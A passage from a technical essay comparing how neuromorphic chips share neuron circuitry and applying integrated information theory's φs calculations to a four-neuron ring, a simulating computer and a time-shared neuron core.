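Spikes on the same core have to wait for each other, but not for long. If all 256 neurons fired at once and each sent its spike to its own core, the last broadcast would finish after about 7 microseconds, while the time constants of these neurons are usually several milliseconds or more. The energy used by the shared bus is more noticeable. At the chip's lower supply voltage, Moradi and colleagues measured 260 picojoules to generate a spike and 2,200 picojoules to broadcast it over the bus.

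The bus can also affect the neuron that fired. On DYNAP-SE2, a neuron that reaches threshold sends a request to the encoder and resets only after the encoder acknowledges it. If the encoder is busy with another neuron, the spike lasts longer. The delay is usually a few nanoseconds, but the neuron's own circuit does not complete the cycle of firing and resetting alone.

TrueNorth also sends spikes as addresses over shared wires, but its neurons' potentials pass through a shared circuit too. On DYNAP-SE, each neuron's potential stays within the neuron, and the shared parts carry only information about its spikes.

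### Synapses as an array of circuits

Connections have a more definite place on the chip in a synapse array. On Spikey, input lines run across the array in rows and each neuron has its own column, with a synapse circuit at every crossing. If A drives a row, the synapse where that row meets B's column is the connection from A to B. This synapse stores a four-bit weight and turns each pulse on the row into a current on B's column. A circuit at the start of the row takes its input either from another neuron on the chip or from an external source. Pulses between neurons on the chip travel in continuous time, but external spikes reach the chip as digital packets. Spikey is closer than DYNAP-SE to the dedicated ring in the earlier example, where a wire ran from each neuron to the next.

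BrainScaleS-2 also uses an array, but its neurons share rows. One input line can carry spikes from as many as 64 neurons, one after another, each with a six-bit address. Each synapse circuit compares the address with the one it stores and sends out a current pulse of about four nanoseconds if they match. Changing the address takes another four nanoseconds, so a line carries at most 125 million spikes per second. On the output side, circuits that serve up to 64 neurons align the spikes to a 125 MHz clock and put them on a common bus. The membrane evolves continuously, but its spikes leave in steps of eight nanoseconds, or eight microseconds of model time.

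Other designers have combined an array with subthreshold neurons. ROLLS, another Zurich chip, has 256 neurons and an array of 256 by 512 synapses. Half of its synapses can learn, and the others weaken or recover depending on recent use. Indiveri and Sandamirskaya argue that having learning circuits at each connection makes learning efficient, because a shared circuit would have to fetch each weight from memory and write it back whenever it changed.

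Even in an array, a neuron's synapses share some circuitry. On BrainScaleS-2, every synapse in a column adds its pulse to one of two long wires, one for excitation and one for inhibition. The wire's capacitance smooths the pulses, as the four integrators do on DYNAP-SE.

### Digital chips with a circuit for every neuron

μBrain has dedicated neurons without analog circuits. Stuijt, Sifalakis and colleagues (2021), in *μBrain*, designed it for small sensors that classify signals such as hand gestures seen by radar. Every neuron has its own accumulator, a digital circuit that adds the weight of each arriving spike to a running total. When the total exceeds what the accumulator can hold, it overflows, and the neuron fires. There is no tick and no global clock. Each neuron updates when a spike arrives and otherwise keeps its total.

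Without a tick, nothing prompts the circuit to reduce a stored number, so a leak is awkward to implement. μBrain's neurons have no leak by default. A user can add one by connecting a periodic signal to one of the neuron's inputs, so that each pulse removes part of the total, but this signal needs a clock outside the neuron. Giving each neuron its own circuit is therefore not enough to make time represent itself.

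The neurons in each layer share an input path. An arbiter in front of the layer releases simultaneous spikes one at a time. Each spike selects a set of weights, and all neurons in the layer add their own weight at the same time. Since the chip has no global clock, the arbiter contains a small oscillator that runs only when a spike is waiting, with a delay of about 100 nanoseconds to keep the steps in order. Inside the chip, spikes travel as plain pulses on their own lines, and the chip uses addresses only to communicate with the outside.

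Stuijt and colleagues did not consider time-multiplexing worthwhile for networks of this size. The weights take up most of the chip, so merging the neurons' circuits would save very little area. The chip used 70 microwatts on the gesture task. *Design of Many-Core Big Little μBrain for Energy-Efficient Embedded Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) puts its standing power at about 40 microwatts, so more than half of that went into keeping idle circuits on.

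Abderrahmane and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on an FPGA. They wrote three versions of the same networks: one with a circuit for every neuron, one with a single circuit per layer, and a hybrid with a circuit for every neuron in the first hidden layer and a single circuit for each later layer. They chose the hybrid, which combines dedicated and virtual neurons in one network, because most spikes occur in the first layers, where shared circuits would cause delays.

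For a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 outputs, the fully parallel version needed 31,461 logic blocks and the shared version 1,714. In a simulation of a smaller network, with ten hidden neurons, the parallel version used less energy, about 3.3 microjoules per image compared with 27 for the shared version. It was also faster, finishing in a quarter of a microsecond or less compared with about six microseconds. The simulator's designers acknowledge that its estimates are coarse, but the differences are large enough that their direction is credible.

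Even the fully parallel version handles spikes in sequence. A counter feeds input spikes to the first hidden layer one at a time, and on each clock cycle every neuron in the layer adds its weight for the current spike. Although every neuron has its own circuit, neurons in the second hidden layer can respond only when the whole first layer has finished and the counter signals them to begin.

### Analog circuits that many neurons share

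The opposite combination is analog states with shared circuits. An analog state is a physical quantity, so a chip cannot copy it to memory and back as easily as a number. Integrate-and-fire array transceivers (IFATs) leave it in place. Each neuron stores its membrane potential as charge on its own capacitor, and many neurons share the circuitry that changes and checks that charge.

A spike arrives with the address of its target neuron. Switches connect that neuron's capacitor to the common circuit, which adds or removes a small amount of charge and compares the voltage with the threshold. If the neuron fires, the chip sends out the neuron's address and resets the capacitor. The switches then disconnect the capacitor. These are virtual neurons with analog memory. Between turns, each neuron is stored as charge on its own capacitor, whereas a TrueNorth neuron is stored as a row of bits.

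An isolated capacitor keeps most of its charge, so the shared circuit has to supply the model's leak. Some charge still escapes. If the capacitor drained as slowly as a DYNAP-SE2 neuron at its lowest leak setting, it would lose about a tenth of a millivolt in a millisecond. The designers do not intend this loss to represent anything, but it changes the neuron's state while the circuit is serving other neurons.

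This arrangement may explain the disagreement over whether IFAT's neurons share hardware, because each neuron has its own capacitor but not its own circuit to act on it. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* describes MN-IFAT, a version that uses the Mihalas–Niebur model instead of the leaky integrate-and-fire model and can produce several kinds of spiking behaviour.

On BrainScaleS-2, whether a neuron is dedicated or virtual depends on the chip's mode as well as on its silicon. In the spiking mode, each neuron has its own circuit, and the network can be no larger than the chip. In the mode for conventional artificial neural networks, which do not spike, the chip switches off the leak, and each membrane sums the input that arrives during a fixed interval. A converter then turns the voltage into a number, and a processor resets the membrane. The same circuits can now compute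 the next part of the network, with intermediate results in digital memory. Schemmel and colleagues note that this time-multiplexing allows networks of any size that the external memory can hold.

The table sorts the chips by what their neurons share, with TrueNorth for comparison.

| Chip | Neuron circuit (soma) | Synapses | Wiring between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | One circuit for 256 neurons | Weights and connections in memory; same shared circuit | Shared network; spikes as addresses |
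| DYNAP-SE | Own, analog | 64 entries per neuron, which use four integrators | Shared encoder, routers and broadcast bus |
| DYNAP-SE2 | Own, analog | 64 synapse circuits per neuron, which use four dendrites | As on DYNAP-SE, plus optional resistors between neighbours |
| Neurogrid | Own, analog | Shared weights | Shared branching network |
| Spikey | Own, analog | Own circuit for each connection | One source per input row; packets for external spikes |
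| BrainScaleS-2, spiking mode | Own, analog | Own circuit for each connection | Up to 64 senders per input line; shared output buses |
| BrainScaleS-2, non-spiking mode | Analog, reusable for many neurons | Analog, reusable for many connections | Results pass through digital memory |
| μBrain | Own, digital | Weights in memory beside the neurons | Separate lines; one arbiter per layer |
| Fully parallel FPGA design | Own, digital | Weights read for one spike at a time | One counter per layer, which feeds in spikes in sequence |
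| IFAT | Shared, but with a capacitor for each neuron | Shared | Shared; spikes as addresses |

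## How integrated information theory picks out one system

Neurons on these chips may share encoders, buses, settings or the update circuit, so it is not obvious where one system ends and the next begins. IIT draws the boundaries by calculating a number, φs, for every set of units that might form a system. φs measures how much of its power over its own states a set loses when it is cut at its weakest point. A set is conscious only if its φs is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation. Later papers by some of the same researchers extend it to coarser units and change the treatment of deterministic systems. The second change lowers the four-neuron ring's φs from 2 to 0.

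### Existence as causal power

IIT starts from experience. Its proponents hold that every experience exists for its subject, is specific and unified, and has definite borders and an internal structure. Albantakis and colleagues' 2022 preprint gives the example of someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The person does not experience the left side of the scene separately from the right, and the wall behind their head is not part of the experience.

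Each of these properties becomes a requirement on physical systems. Under the theory, something exists physically if it can affect other things and be affected by them, an ability called cause-effect power. A conscious system must have this power over itself, and must have it for specific states, as a whole, with definite borders, and in a structured way.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) go further in *Intrinsic units*. They claim that a physical system, at the finest level, is just the set of probabilities with which its states follow one another, with no need for mass or charge underneath. If they are right, the difference between a binary number in memory and a charge on a capacitor matters to IIT only if it leads to different transition probabilities.

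### The ring as four units

The calculation needs a set of units whose states someone could set and observe. Time advances in discrete steps, and each unit's next state may depend on the current state of every unit but not on the other units' next states. In the ring, the obvious choice is to use the four neurons as units, each either firing (1) or silent (0), and one tick as the step. The description can leave out the number a neuron stores between ticks, because it never affects whether the neuron fires. Each state lists the neurons in the order A, B, C, D, so 1000 means that only A is firing.

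To find the transition probabilities, an experimenter sets the ring to each of its sixteen states and records what follows. Each state always leads to the same pattern shifted by one place, so 1000 leads to 0100 and 1100 leads to 0110. Watching the ring without setting its state would reveal less, because a ring that starts with a single spike visits only four of the sixteen states. IIT also gives all sixteen states equal weight when it calculates what would happen by chance, regardless of how often each one occurs in practice.

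For a real chip, the list of units would include transistors or smaller parts. Albantakis and colleagues accept that any practical model will leave some units out.

### Holding the rest of the world still

Any subset of the units is a candidate system, and all units outside it are background conditions. For the system's effects, the calculation fixes the background in its current state. For its causes, the calculation uses the background's state one step earlier, weighting each possible earlier state by its probability given the present.

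The pair {A, B} shows why the cause and effect sides need different treatment. Suppose A has just fired, so that C and D are silent background. On the effect side, D's silence means that A will be silent on the next tick whatever A and B do, so the only influence left inside the pair is A's on B. On the cause side, D must have fired on the previous tick, because A is firing now. The 2022 preprint held the background in its current state for causes as well. With D fixed as silent, A could never have fired, and the pair's actual state would have been impossible. The 2023 version avoids this.

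### The cause and effect that a state specifies

The current state makes some next states more likely than chance. The strength of its hold on a possible next state s′ is its intrinsic information:

ii = p(s′|s) · log₂( p(s′|s) / p(s′) )

Here p(s′|s) is the probability that the current state s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the average of that probability over all states the system could be in. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of s′ above this average. The factor in front lowers the value when the probability is spread over several outcomes. The system *specifies* the next state with the highest ii, and a similar formula gives the earlier state that the system specifies as its cause.

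If the ring is in state 1000, the next state is certain to be 0100, which has a chance probability of 1/16, so ii is log₂ 16, or 4 ibits. An ibit is a bit weighted by a probability. The previous state, 0001, also has an ii of 4. Outside influences can make the state a system specifies differ from the one that actually occurs, but in the ring they are the same.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, show how much noise and redundancy reduce intrinsic information (ii). Their example has four deterministic units, with ii of 4 on both the cause and effect sides. When one unit responds as before only 60% of the time, and does the opposite otherwise, ii falls to 1.95 on both sides. If instead one unit duplicates another's function, two earlier states can lead to the present one, and ii falls to 3 on the effect side and 1.5 on the cause side.

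### Cutting the ring at its weakest point

A high ii does not make four neurons one system, because four unrelated neurons could have the same total. The next step is to cut the candidate system into two or more parts. For each part, the cut removes its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. A unit that loses an input behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be in either state. The loss on the effect side is

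φe(θ) = p(s′|s) · log₂( p(s′|s) / p_θ(s′|s) )

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state that the system specifies, θ is the cut, and p_θ(s′|s) is the probability that s leads to s′ after the cut. If the cut makes s′ more likely, φe counts as zero. The cause side has a matching formula for φc, and the loss for the cut is the smaller of φe and φc, because a system has to be one whole in both directions.

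When the system is in state 1000, cutting the connection from D to A leaves A with an even chance of being silent on the next tick. The probability that the next state is 0100 drops from 1 to 1/2, so φe is log₂ 2, or 1.

That does not make φs equal to 1, because IIT divides each loss by the largest loss that the same cut could cause in any system of that size, and takes the cut with the smallest ratio as the weakest point. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the number of connections that could run across the cut, whether or not they exist. Without the division, cutting off a single unit would tend to look like the weakest point, even in a network of two large groups joined by only a few connections. The table compares some cuts of the ring.

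| Cut | Existing connections cut | Possible connections cut | Probability of 0100 | φe | φe per possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs to A | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| From {C, D} to {A, B} | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Between {A, B} and {C, D}, both ways | 2 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| The same, and also from B to A | 2 | 9 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Between all four neurons | 4 | 12 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.33 |

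The cut in the fourth row has the lowest ratio. It divides the ring into three parts, A, B and {C, D}. No connection runs from B to A, so cutting in that direction adds no loss but raises the number of possible connections the cut removes to nine. The theory uses the ratio only to choose the cut. φs is the loss before division, which is 2. The cause side gives the same value, because each lost connection also halves the probability that 0001 leads to 1000.

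The result would be 2 even without the three-part cut. The cuts in the second and third rows tie at 0.25, and IIT resolves such ties in favour of the larger loss.

All sixteen states of the ring have a φs of 2, including the one in which no neuron ever fires. In that state, each neuron's silence still ensures that the next neuron stays silent, and φs depends on what the neurons would do after an intervention as well as on what they are doing.

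### Influence that does not come back

If one part of a system affects the rest but the rest doesn't affect it, φs is zero. Suppose someone removes the ring's connection from D to A, leaving three of its four connections as a chain from A to B to C to D, and A stays silent. D still receives input but affects nothing. Cutting D's outputs removes no existing connection, so the probability of the specified state is the same before and after the cut. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so φe is zero. No cut can have a lower ratio, so the chain's φs is also zero.

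This is why cuts need a direction. A cut that removed the connections both ways would sever the input to D and produce a loss, which would suggest that D belonged to the whole. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues argue that D cannot belong, because it does not help specify the state of the other units.

The argument applies to any network, however large or active, in which some part cannot influence another back. φs is above zero only if every unit can reach every other through some path of connections. This does not guarantee a high value, because weak paths also lower φs.

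Marshall, Grasso and colleagues show this with networks of four noisy units that differ only in connection strength. A symmetric network has a φs of 0.34, about 48% of its intrinsic information. When the units form two strongly connected pairs with weak connections between them, φs is 0.15, or 21%. With three strongly connected units and one weakly connected unit, it is 0.06, or 10%.

### Complexes do not overlap

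Several overlapping sets of units can have a positive φs, but an experience has definite borders, so on this theory only one set can be its basis. Albantakis and colleagues choose the set with the highest φs, on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". This set is a complex, and the sets that overlap it, including its subsets and supersets, are not conscious. In one example with three units, the best pair has a φs of 0.17, compared with 0.13 for all three units and 0.04 for one unit of the pair alone. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit is part of its background.

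The search then continues among the remaining units, so one network can contain several complexes. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues analyse a network of eight noisy units. Five of them form a loop, two others are closely connected to each other, and the last mostly influences itself. The network divides into three complexes:

- the single unit, with a φs of 0.49
- the loop of five, with 0.12
- the pair, with 0.06

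A complex must have a higher φs than any set of units it overlaps, but it need not have the highest in the network. If the loop's units are added to a set one at a time, the set's φs stays low until the fifth unit joins, because before that some cut can always avoid the strongest connections. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest value, neither has definite borders, so both are ruled out as complexes.

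Any smaller group of the ring's neurons lacks a path back to its starting point, so it scores zero. The four neurons together are therefore a complex, as long as no overlapping set scores higher. On an actual chip, the sets to compare would also include ones containing registers, wires or a clock.

### φs and Φ

IIT uses lowercase φs to identify complexes and capital Φ to measure how much consciousness a complex has. Φ is calculated in a further step from the causal power of every subset of the complex.

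If a subset of the complex's units has a cause and an effect within the complex that do not reduce to those of its parts, that cause and effect form a *distinction*. Distinctions form a *relation* where their causes or effects overlap in the same state. Each distinction and each relation has an integrated-information value, and Φ is the sum of these values. According to IIT, the structure made up of these distinctions and relations is identical to the experience, so it determines both what the experience is like and how much of it there is.

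In the ring, each neuron alone determines the previous state of its predecessor and the next state of its successor, so there are four distinctions of 1 ibit each. Larger groups of neurons add no distinctions, because their effects divide into those of single neurons. In the 2023 version of the theory, Φ is therefore at least 4 before counting relations, while φs is 2. A set whose φs is zero cannot be a complex, so it has no Φ, however much its parts affect one another.

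### Which units, and how long a step

The result for the ring depends on treating neurons as the units and a tick as the time step. In IIT, the correct units and time step are those that give the complex the highest φs. The analyst cannot choose them, because an experience cannot depend on someone else's description. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) was among the first studies of integrated information across scales, and this line of research showed that coarse units can have higher integrated information than the fine units they consist of.

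Marshall, Findlay and colleagues give the current rules. Micro units are the finest parts that anyone could manipulate and observe. A macro unit combines several micro units, several micro steps, or both. Defining one requires its micro units, the number of micro steps it covers, a rule that turns their sequence of states into one state, and a share of the background. The rule must yield exactly two states. If a macro unit had more, mechanisms inside it would distinguish among them, and the coarse description would include causal power that belongs to the fine one. A neuron in the ring meets this condition if its only states are firing and silent, but not if its stored number is also part of its state.

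#### What may form a macro unit

A macro unit, treated as a system, must have a φs that is above zero and higher than that of any valid system made from some of its parts, at the same time scale or a finer one. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues call such a unit "maximally irreducible within". The unit may have a lower φs than a larger set that contains it, because only a complex has to score higher than such sets.

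One test of the rule uses four noisy units arranged in a square, with strong connections between horizontal neighbours. Each unit alone has a φs of 0.024. With no connection between vertical neighbours, a vertical pair has a φs of zero and cannot be a macro unit. A very weak connection raises the pair's φs to 0.005, which is still lower than that of either member alone. Only a strong vertical connection makes the pair a possible macro unit. Earlier versions of the framework tested only the whole system for irreducibility, so cuts often had to go through the middle of macro units. In the current version, cuts go between units.

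#### Shared parts and the elements in between

Two macro units in the same complex cannot share any micro unit, because the causal power of the shared part would then count twice.

A similar rule covers parts that pass influence between macro units but belong to none of them. When an update spans several micro steps, a signal can leave one unit, pass through a background element and reach another unit before the update ends. The calculation therefore starts the background in its current state and lets it change during the update. Each background element that passes influence this way is assigned to at most one macro unit, and the assignment chosen is the one that gives the complex the highest φs. If element W carries signals from both units X and Y and is assigned to X, noise replaces the input from Y. Noise also replaces any influence of X on Z that passes through the parts of a third unit,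 Y. These restrictions apply within a single complex, so two complexes may use the same background. They matter for any circuit that serves several neurons in turn.

#### How many micro steps

An update may span any whole number of micro steps. A macro unit whose update spans eight micro steps can take a new state at every micro step, based on the latest eight. Its parts stay the same throughout, but different parts may determine its state at different steps. Macro units can also consist of intermediate units, for example with two updates of four micro steps each.

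For n parts and τ steps, there are 2^(2^(nτ)) − 2 possible rules. A pair of parts allows 14 rules over one step but about 10^77 over four, so no one could check them all even for two parts.

### Why certainty counts against a system

In the 2023 version, a perfectly predictable system, such as the ring, can have a high φs. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* that this conflicts with the requirement that a system have power over itself. They consider a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can set it to 1 or 0 and see that its state makes a difference. But a unit left alone in state 1 stays there, with no alternative, so in their view its state makes no difference to the unit itself.

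They therefore add a measure of how far a system leaves its next state open, which they call intrinsic differentiation:

i_diff = −log₂ p(s′|s)

Differentiation is zero if s′ is certain to follow and grows as s′ becomes less likely. The earlier quantity ii, now called intrinsic specification, still measures how strongly the system favours s′ over chance. The new φs is the smallest of three quantities: the loss at the weakest cut, the differentiation and the specification. Each is calculated on the cause and effect sides, and the lower value is used. A single unit can't be cut, so only its differentiation and specification count. Differentiation is zero if the unit is completely deterministic, and specification is zero if it is completely random, so φs is zero in both cases. For a single unit that tends to keep its state, φs is highest, at 0.427, when the unit keeps its state about 74% of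 the time.

The ring's next state is certain, so its differentiation is −log₂ 1 = 0, and its φs is also zero. With neurons as units and ticks as steps, the ring is no longer a complex.

Noise makes the ring's φs nonzero again. Suppose each neuron copies its predecessor with probability q and does the opposite otherwise. The next state that the ring specifies then has probability q⁴, and a neuron whose input is cut matches that state with probability 1/2 instead of q. Two connections cross the weakest cut, so the loss there is 2q⁴(1 + log₂ q). Differentiation is −4 log₂ q. Specification is always twice the loss at the cut, so it never determines φs.

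| Probability of a correct copy, q | Loss at the weakest cut (φs in 2023) | Differentiation | φs under the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.66 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The revised φs peaks at about 0.86, when each neuron makes a mistake on roughly one tick in seven. If each neuron erred only once in a million ticks, φs would be about 0.000006, so a ring as reliable as digital designers aim for would have almost no φs under the revision.

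Alternatives can come from sources other than random errors. Mayner and colleagues point out that several fine-grained states can correspond to the same state of a macro unit, so the unit can have more than one possible next state even if its fine-grained parts are almost deterministic. Changes in the background during a long update can have the same effect. The ring's stored numbers do not create alternatives, because they never affect the next spikes.

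The revision can also change which grain has the higher φs. Mayner and colleagues return to an example from the work on macro units, in which each of two noisy units approximates an AND gate, usually turning on only if both were on. The parameter p is the chance that a unit turns on when both were off, and also the chance that it fails to turn on when both were on. At p = 0.05, the earlier calculation gave the pair a higher φs as one macro unit than as two micro units. Under the revision, the macro unit has the higher φs only if p is above about 0.096, so at 0.05 the two micro units now score higher.

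## What integrated information theory says of neurons that share a circuit

Nobody has published a φs for a chip with virtual neurons. The nearest calculation is for a small stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out one after another on the same central hardware. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to such a computer and to the four-unit system it simulated. They found that the two behave identically, but only the simulated system forms a single complex. A neuron core resembles their computer in some respects, and the result applies to it only to that extent.

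### Four units and the computer that simulates them

The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer has 117 units of the same simple, two-state kind. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a later account by four of the same researchers, explain how it works:

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation.
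2. The program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table, which gives the state that follows each state.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among many inputs, combines the current state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the next state until a clock lets the data registers take it over. Frequency dividers turn the clock's fast beat into slower ones.

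The computer takes eight updates to simulate one transition of the target, and its data registers hold the same state throughout those updates. An observer who reads the registers once every eight updates sees the target's endless sequence of states.

Under the 2023 version of IIT, the target is one complex, with many distinctions and relations and a Φ that is high for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into 24 smaller complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6. Marshall and colleagues report that this result holds across the computer's states.

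Findlay and colleagues then simulated a second target, made up of W, X, Y and Z. It follows Rule 110, under which each cell in a row takes a next state that depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target's cause-effect structure differed substantially from the first target's. The computer simulated the new target just as faithfully with a different table in its program registers, but the computer's own structures stayed small and much the same. IIT therefore assigns different experiences to the two targets, but almost no change in experience to the computer when it switches from simulating one to simulating the other.

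With more memory, the same architecture can also simulate any target of this kind, and according to Marshall and colleagues, it remains fragmented at every size. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could in principle simulate human behaviour, possibly even neuron by neuron, without having a human's experience. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, use the same example to argue that a computer simulating a brain would not have free will, since under IIT it would not exist as one entity that could cause anything.

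The calculation is strong evidence of what IIT implies for this machine, but not that IIT is true. All of these papers come from researchers who developed the theory.

### Why the computer falls apart

Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, which they describe as "centralized pathways or components through which causal interactions are funneled". In the target, P can affect Q directly. In the computer, P′ and every other register can affect Q′ only through the multiplexer and the buffers.

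An example with made-up numbers shows why this lowers φs. Take two groups of 20 units that influence each other through a single connection in each direction. A cut between the groups removes two connections, which loses at most 2 ibits. 800 connections could cross that cut, 400 each way, so the loss per possible connection is at most 0.0025. This will therefore almost always be the weakest cut, and the φs of all 40 units is then at most 2, however strongly the units in each group interact. If either group has a φs above 2, it excludes the larger set. A computer has sparse connections like these throughout, so the sets that are not excluded are small.

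The clock is probably a more direct reason for the zero. In ordinary hardware, the clock affects the other parts but none of them affects it, so any set containing the clock and the parts it drives has a φs of zero, for the same reason as a chain of neurons with no path back to its start. The program registers have the same effect if the simulation never rewrites them. Without the clock and the program, the remaining registers, multiplexer and buffers do form a loop, but the bottlenecks prevent it from being a large complex.

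IIT's proponents expected something like this well before the calculation. *Consciousness* (2014), an essay by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, suggests that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many small complexes that exist on the timescale of its clock. The reason given is that a logic gate has few inputs and outputs, whereas neurons in the cortex have thousands of connections. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts the same fragmentation whatever software the machine runs. Giving a virtual neuron many inputs would not change this. Each TrueNorth neuron can receive signals from 256 input lines, but those connections are bits in a row of memory, and the gates that process them have only the inputs that the designers wired in.

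#### Coarser descriptions of the computer

An analysis under IIT must also consider grains coarser than logic gates, because one of them might have a higher φs. An obvious candidate treats each of the four data registers as a unit and eight updates as the time step. At that grain, the computer's transitions exactly match the target's.

Marshall and colleagues reject this for two reasons. First, the groups of parts that qualify as units under IIT do not correspond to the simulated units, so being able to read P's state from P′ does not make P′ a unit that could belong to a complex. Second, the bottlenecks remain at coarser grains. Both arguments are structural, because there are far too many possible macro units to search exhaustively.

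#### A later change to the measure

The comparison with the target depends on the version of φs. The target repeats its sequence of states indefinitely, so each next state is certain. Under the revision that Mayner and colleagues proposed in 2026, this certainty reduces φs to zero. At the grain of single units and single updates, the target would then no longer be a complex, and if the computer's gates are all deterministic too, its 24 small complexes would also disappear.

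The computer gains nothing from this, but the contrast between the two systems disappears at that grain. Marshall and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they propose adding indeterminism to both the target and the next machine they analyse. Until someone repeats the calculation that way, the contrast has been shown only with the 2023 measure.

### How far a neuron core resembles the computer

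The shared version of the four-neuron ring has a counterpart for most parts of the 117-unit computer.

| Job | 117-unit computer | Shared ring |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the simulated state | Four data registers | A number and spike bits for each neuron |
| Hold the rule | Transition table in program registers | Halving, adding and comparing, built into the circuit |
| Select what to use next | Multiplexer | Counter |
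| Keep the new state apart from the old | Buffer units | Second spike buffer |
| Hardware updates per simulated step | 8 | 4 |

In both machines, each simulated unit has its own place in memory, but units can affect each other only through central hardware. Both also have a part that sets the order of events independently of the simulated state.

The main difference is that the computer's eight updates are stages in a single lookup that uses the state of all four units, while each of the ring's four micro steps updates a different neuron using only that neuron's number and its predecessor's spike. A neuron core also cannot switch to an arbitrary rule, because its designers built the neuron model into the hardware. SpiNNaker is an exception because it runs its neuron model as software, so the result of Findlay and colleagues applies to it more directly than to TrueNorth or Loihi.

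According to Albantakis and colleagues, one can in principle apply IIT's requirements to any system of units in a state, including a neuron core. The results below for the shared ring are inferences from the published definitions, and nobody has run the calculation.

### The shared ring, one micro step at a time

A simple model of the finest grain takes each stored bit as a unit and one micro step as the time step. The shared ring then has 22 units: two bits for each neuron's number, two buffers of four spike bits, one bit that records which buffer the circuit is reading, a two-bit counter, and a three-bit working register. Including the gates that select, halve, add and compare would bring the total to roughly the size of the computer that Findlay and colleagues analysed.

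At tick 1, A has just fired and the counter has reached B. If the candidate system is the memory, and the counter is part of the background, fixed at B, then only B's entry, or word, interacts with the update circuit. The words for A, C and D keep their values, so each of their bits affects only itself. The circuit reads A's old spike and B's number, then writes B's new spike and number.

Every influence between two different bits therefore acts on B's word. Nothing in B's word affects A's old spike, and C and D do not take part. Any set with bits from two neurons contains a bit that cannot influence the others back, so the set's φs is zero.

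B's word is not integrated either. It stores a two-digit binary number. Halving moves the upper digit into the lower place and puts a zero in the upper place, so the upper digit affects the lower one but not the reverse. Comparing the number with the threshold could have linked the digits, because a reset erases both, but in this ring the incoming spike alone determines whether a neuron fires.

During a TrueNorth neuron's turn, its row of memory and the update circuit might together have a φs above zero. The neuron's leak is a fixed amount, its potential carries over from tick to tick, and every digit of the potential can help decide whether the neuron fires and resets, so the row and the circuit influence each other. That set would last for one micro step. At the next, the circuit would be working with another row, and the first row's bits would be idle again.

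#### The counter

The counter selects which neuron the circuit serves, but no number, spike or gate in the ring changes the counter. Any set that contains the counter and a neuron's word therefore has a φs of zero, and so does the core as a whole.

In clockless hardware, the counter advances only after the circuit signals that it has finished, so the circuit does affect the counter. But if that signal is the same whatever the circuit has calculated, the neurons' states still have no effect on the counter, and the φs of any set that includes both stays at zero.

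Only scattered, very small candidates remain at this grain. A single bit that keeps its own value can have a φs of up to 1 in the 2023 version, and zero under the revision. The counter is not necessarily a whole, because in an ordinary two-bit binary counter the low bit flips at every step and the high bit flips when the low bit is 1, so the low bit affects the high bit but is not affected by it.

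An engineer could also build the counter as four cells that pass a single 1 around in a circle. This counter follows the same rule as the four-neuron ring, with a micro step in place of a tick, so its φs is 2 in the 2023 version of the theory. The shared chip would then contain the same kind of complex as the dedicated ring, but in the part that selects the neurons. This complex would exist whether the simulated neurons were firing or all silent, so under IIT a complex on a chip can be entirely independent of what the chip simulates.

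### The whole tick as one step

The strongest case for virtual neurons uses a coarser grain. Suppose the time step is one full tick (four micro steps) and each neuron's word in memory is a macro unit. The unit is firing if the neuron's newest spike bit is 1 at the end of the tick, and silent otherwise.

This description has the same transitions as the dedicated version with neurons as units. If the macro units were legitimate, the shared ring would have a φs of 2 in the 2023 version of IIT, the same as the dedicated ring. Whether they are legitimate depends on the rules for macro units in *Intrinsic units*, the 2026 paper on grain.

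The limit of two states per macro unit causes no trouble, because the description can leave out the neuron's leftover number.

#### The counter within the tick

The counter moves three times during a tick and returns to its starting point at the end. The theory's current rules let the background change during an update, so the counter steps through A, B, C and D as usual, and every neuron gets its turn. The neurons cannot change the counter, so it does not carry influence from one neuron to another.

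An older rule, from Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi's *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2018), gave a different result. They held everything outside the system fixed while they set the system to its possible states. With the counter fixed at B, the circuit would serve B four times in a row, leaving only the connection from A to B. They also assumed that a macro unit's inputs arrive at the start of its update and its outputs leave at the end. The shared ring nearly meets this condition, because the circuit reads only the old spikes, which stay constant for the whole tick.

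#### The owner of the circuit

The shared circuit is a much harder problem because macro units in the same complex cannot share parts, a rule already in the 2018 paper. The circuit that halves, adds and compares can therefore belong to at most one neuron.

If the shared circuit is assigned to A, the connection from D to A works, because D's spike enters a circuit that is part of A. The connection from A to B also works, because A's influence reaches B through A's own parts. But B can reach C only through A's circuit, and the theory's rules replace influence that passes through a third unit with noise. The same happens to the connection from C to D.

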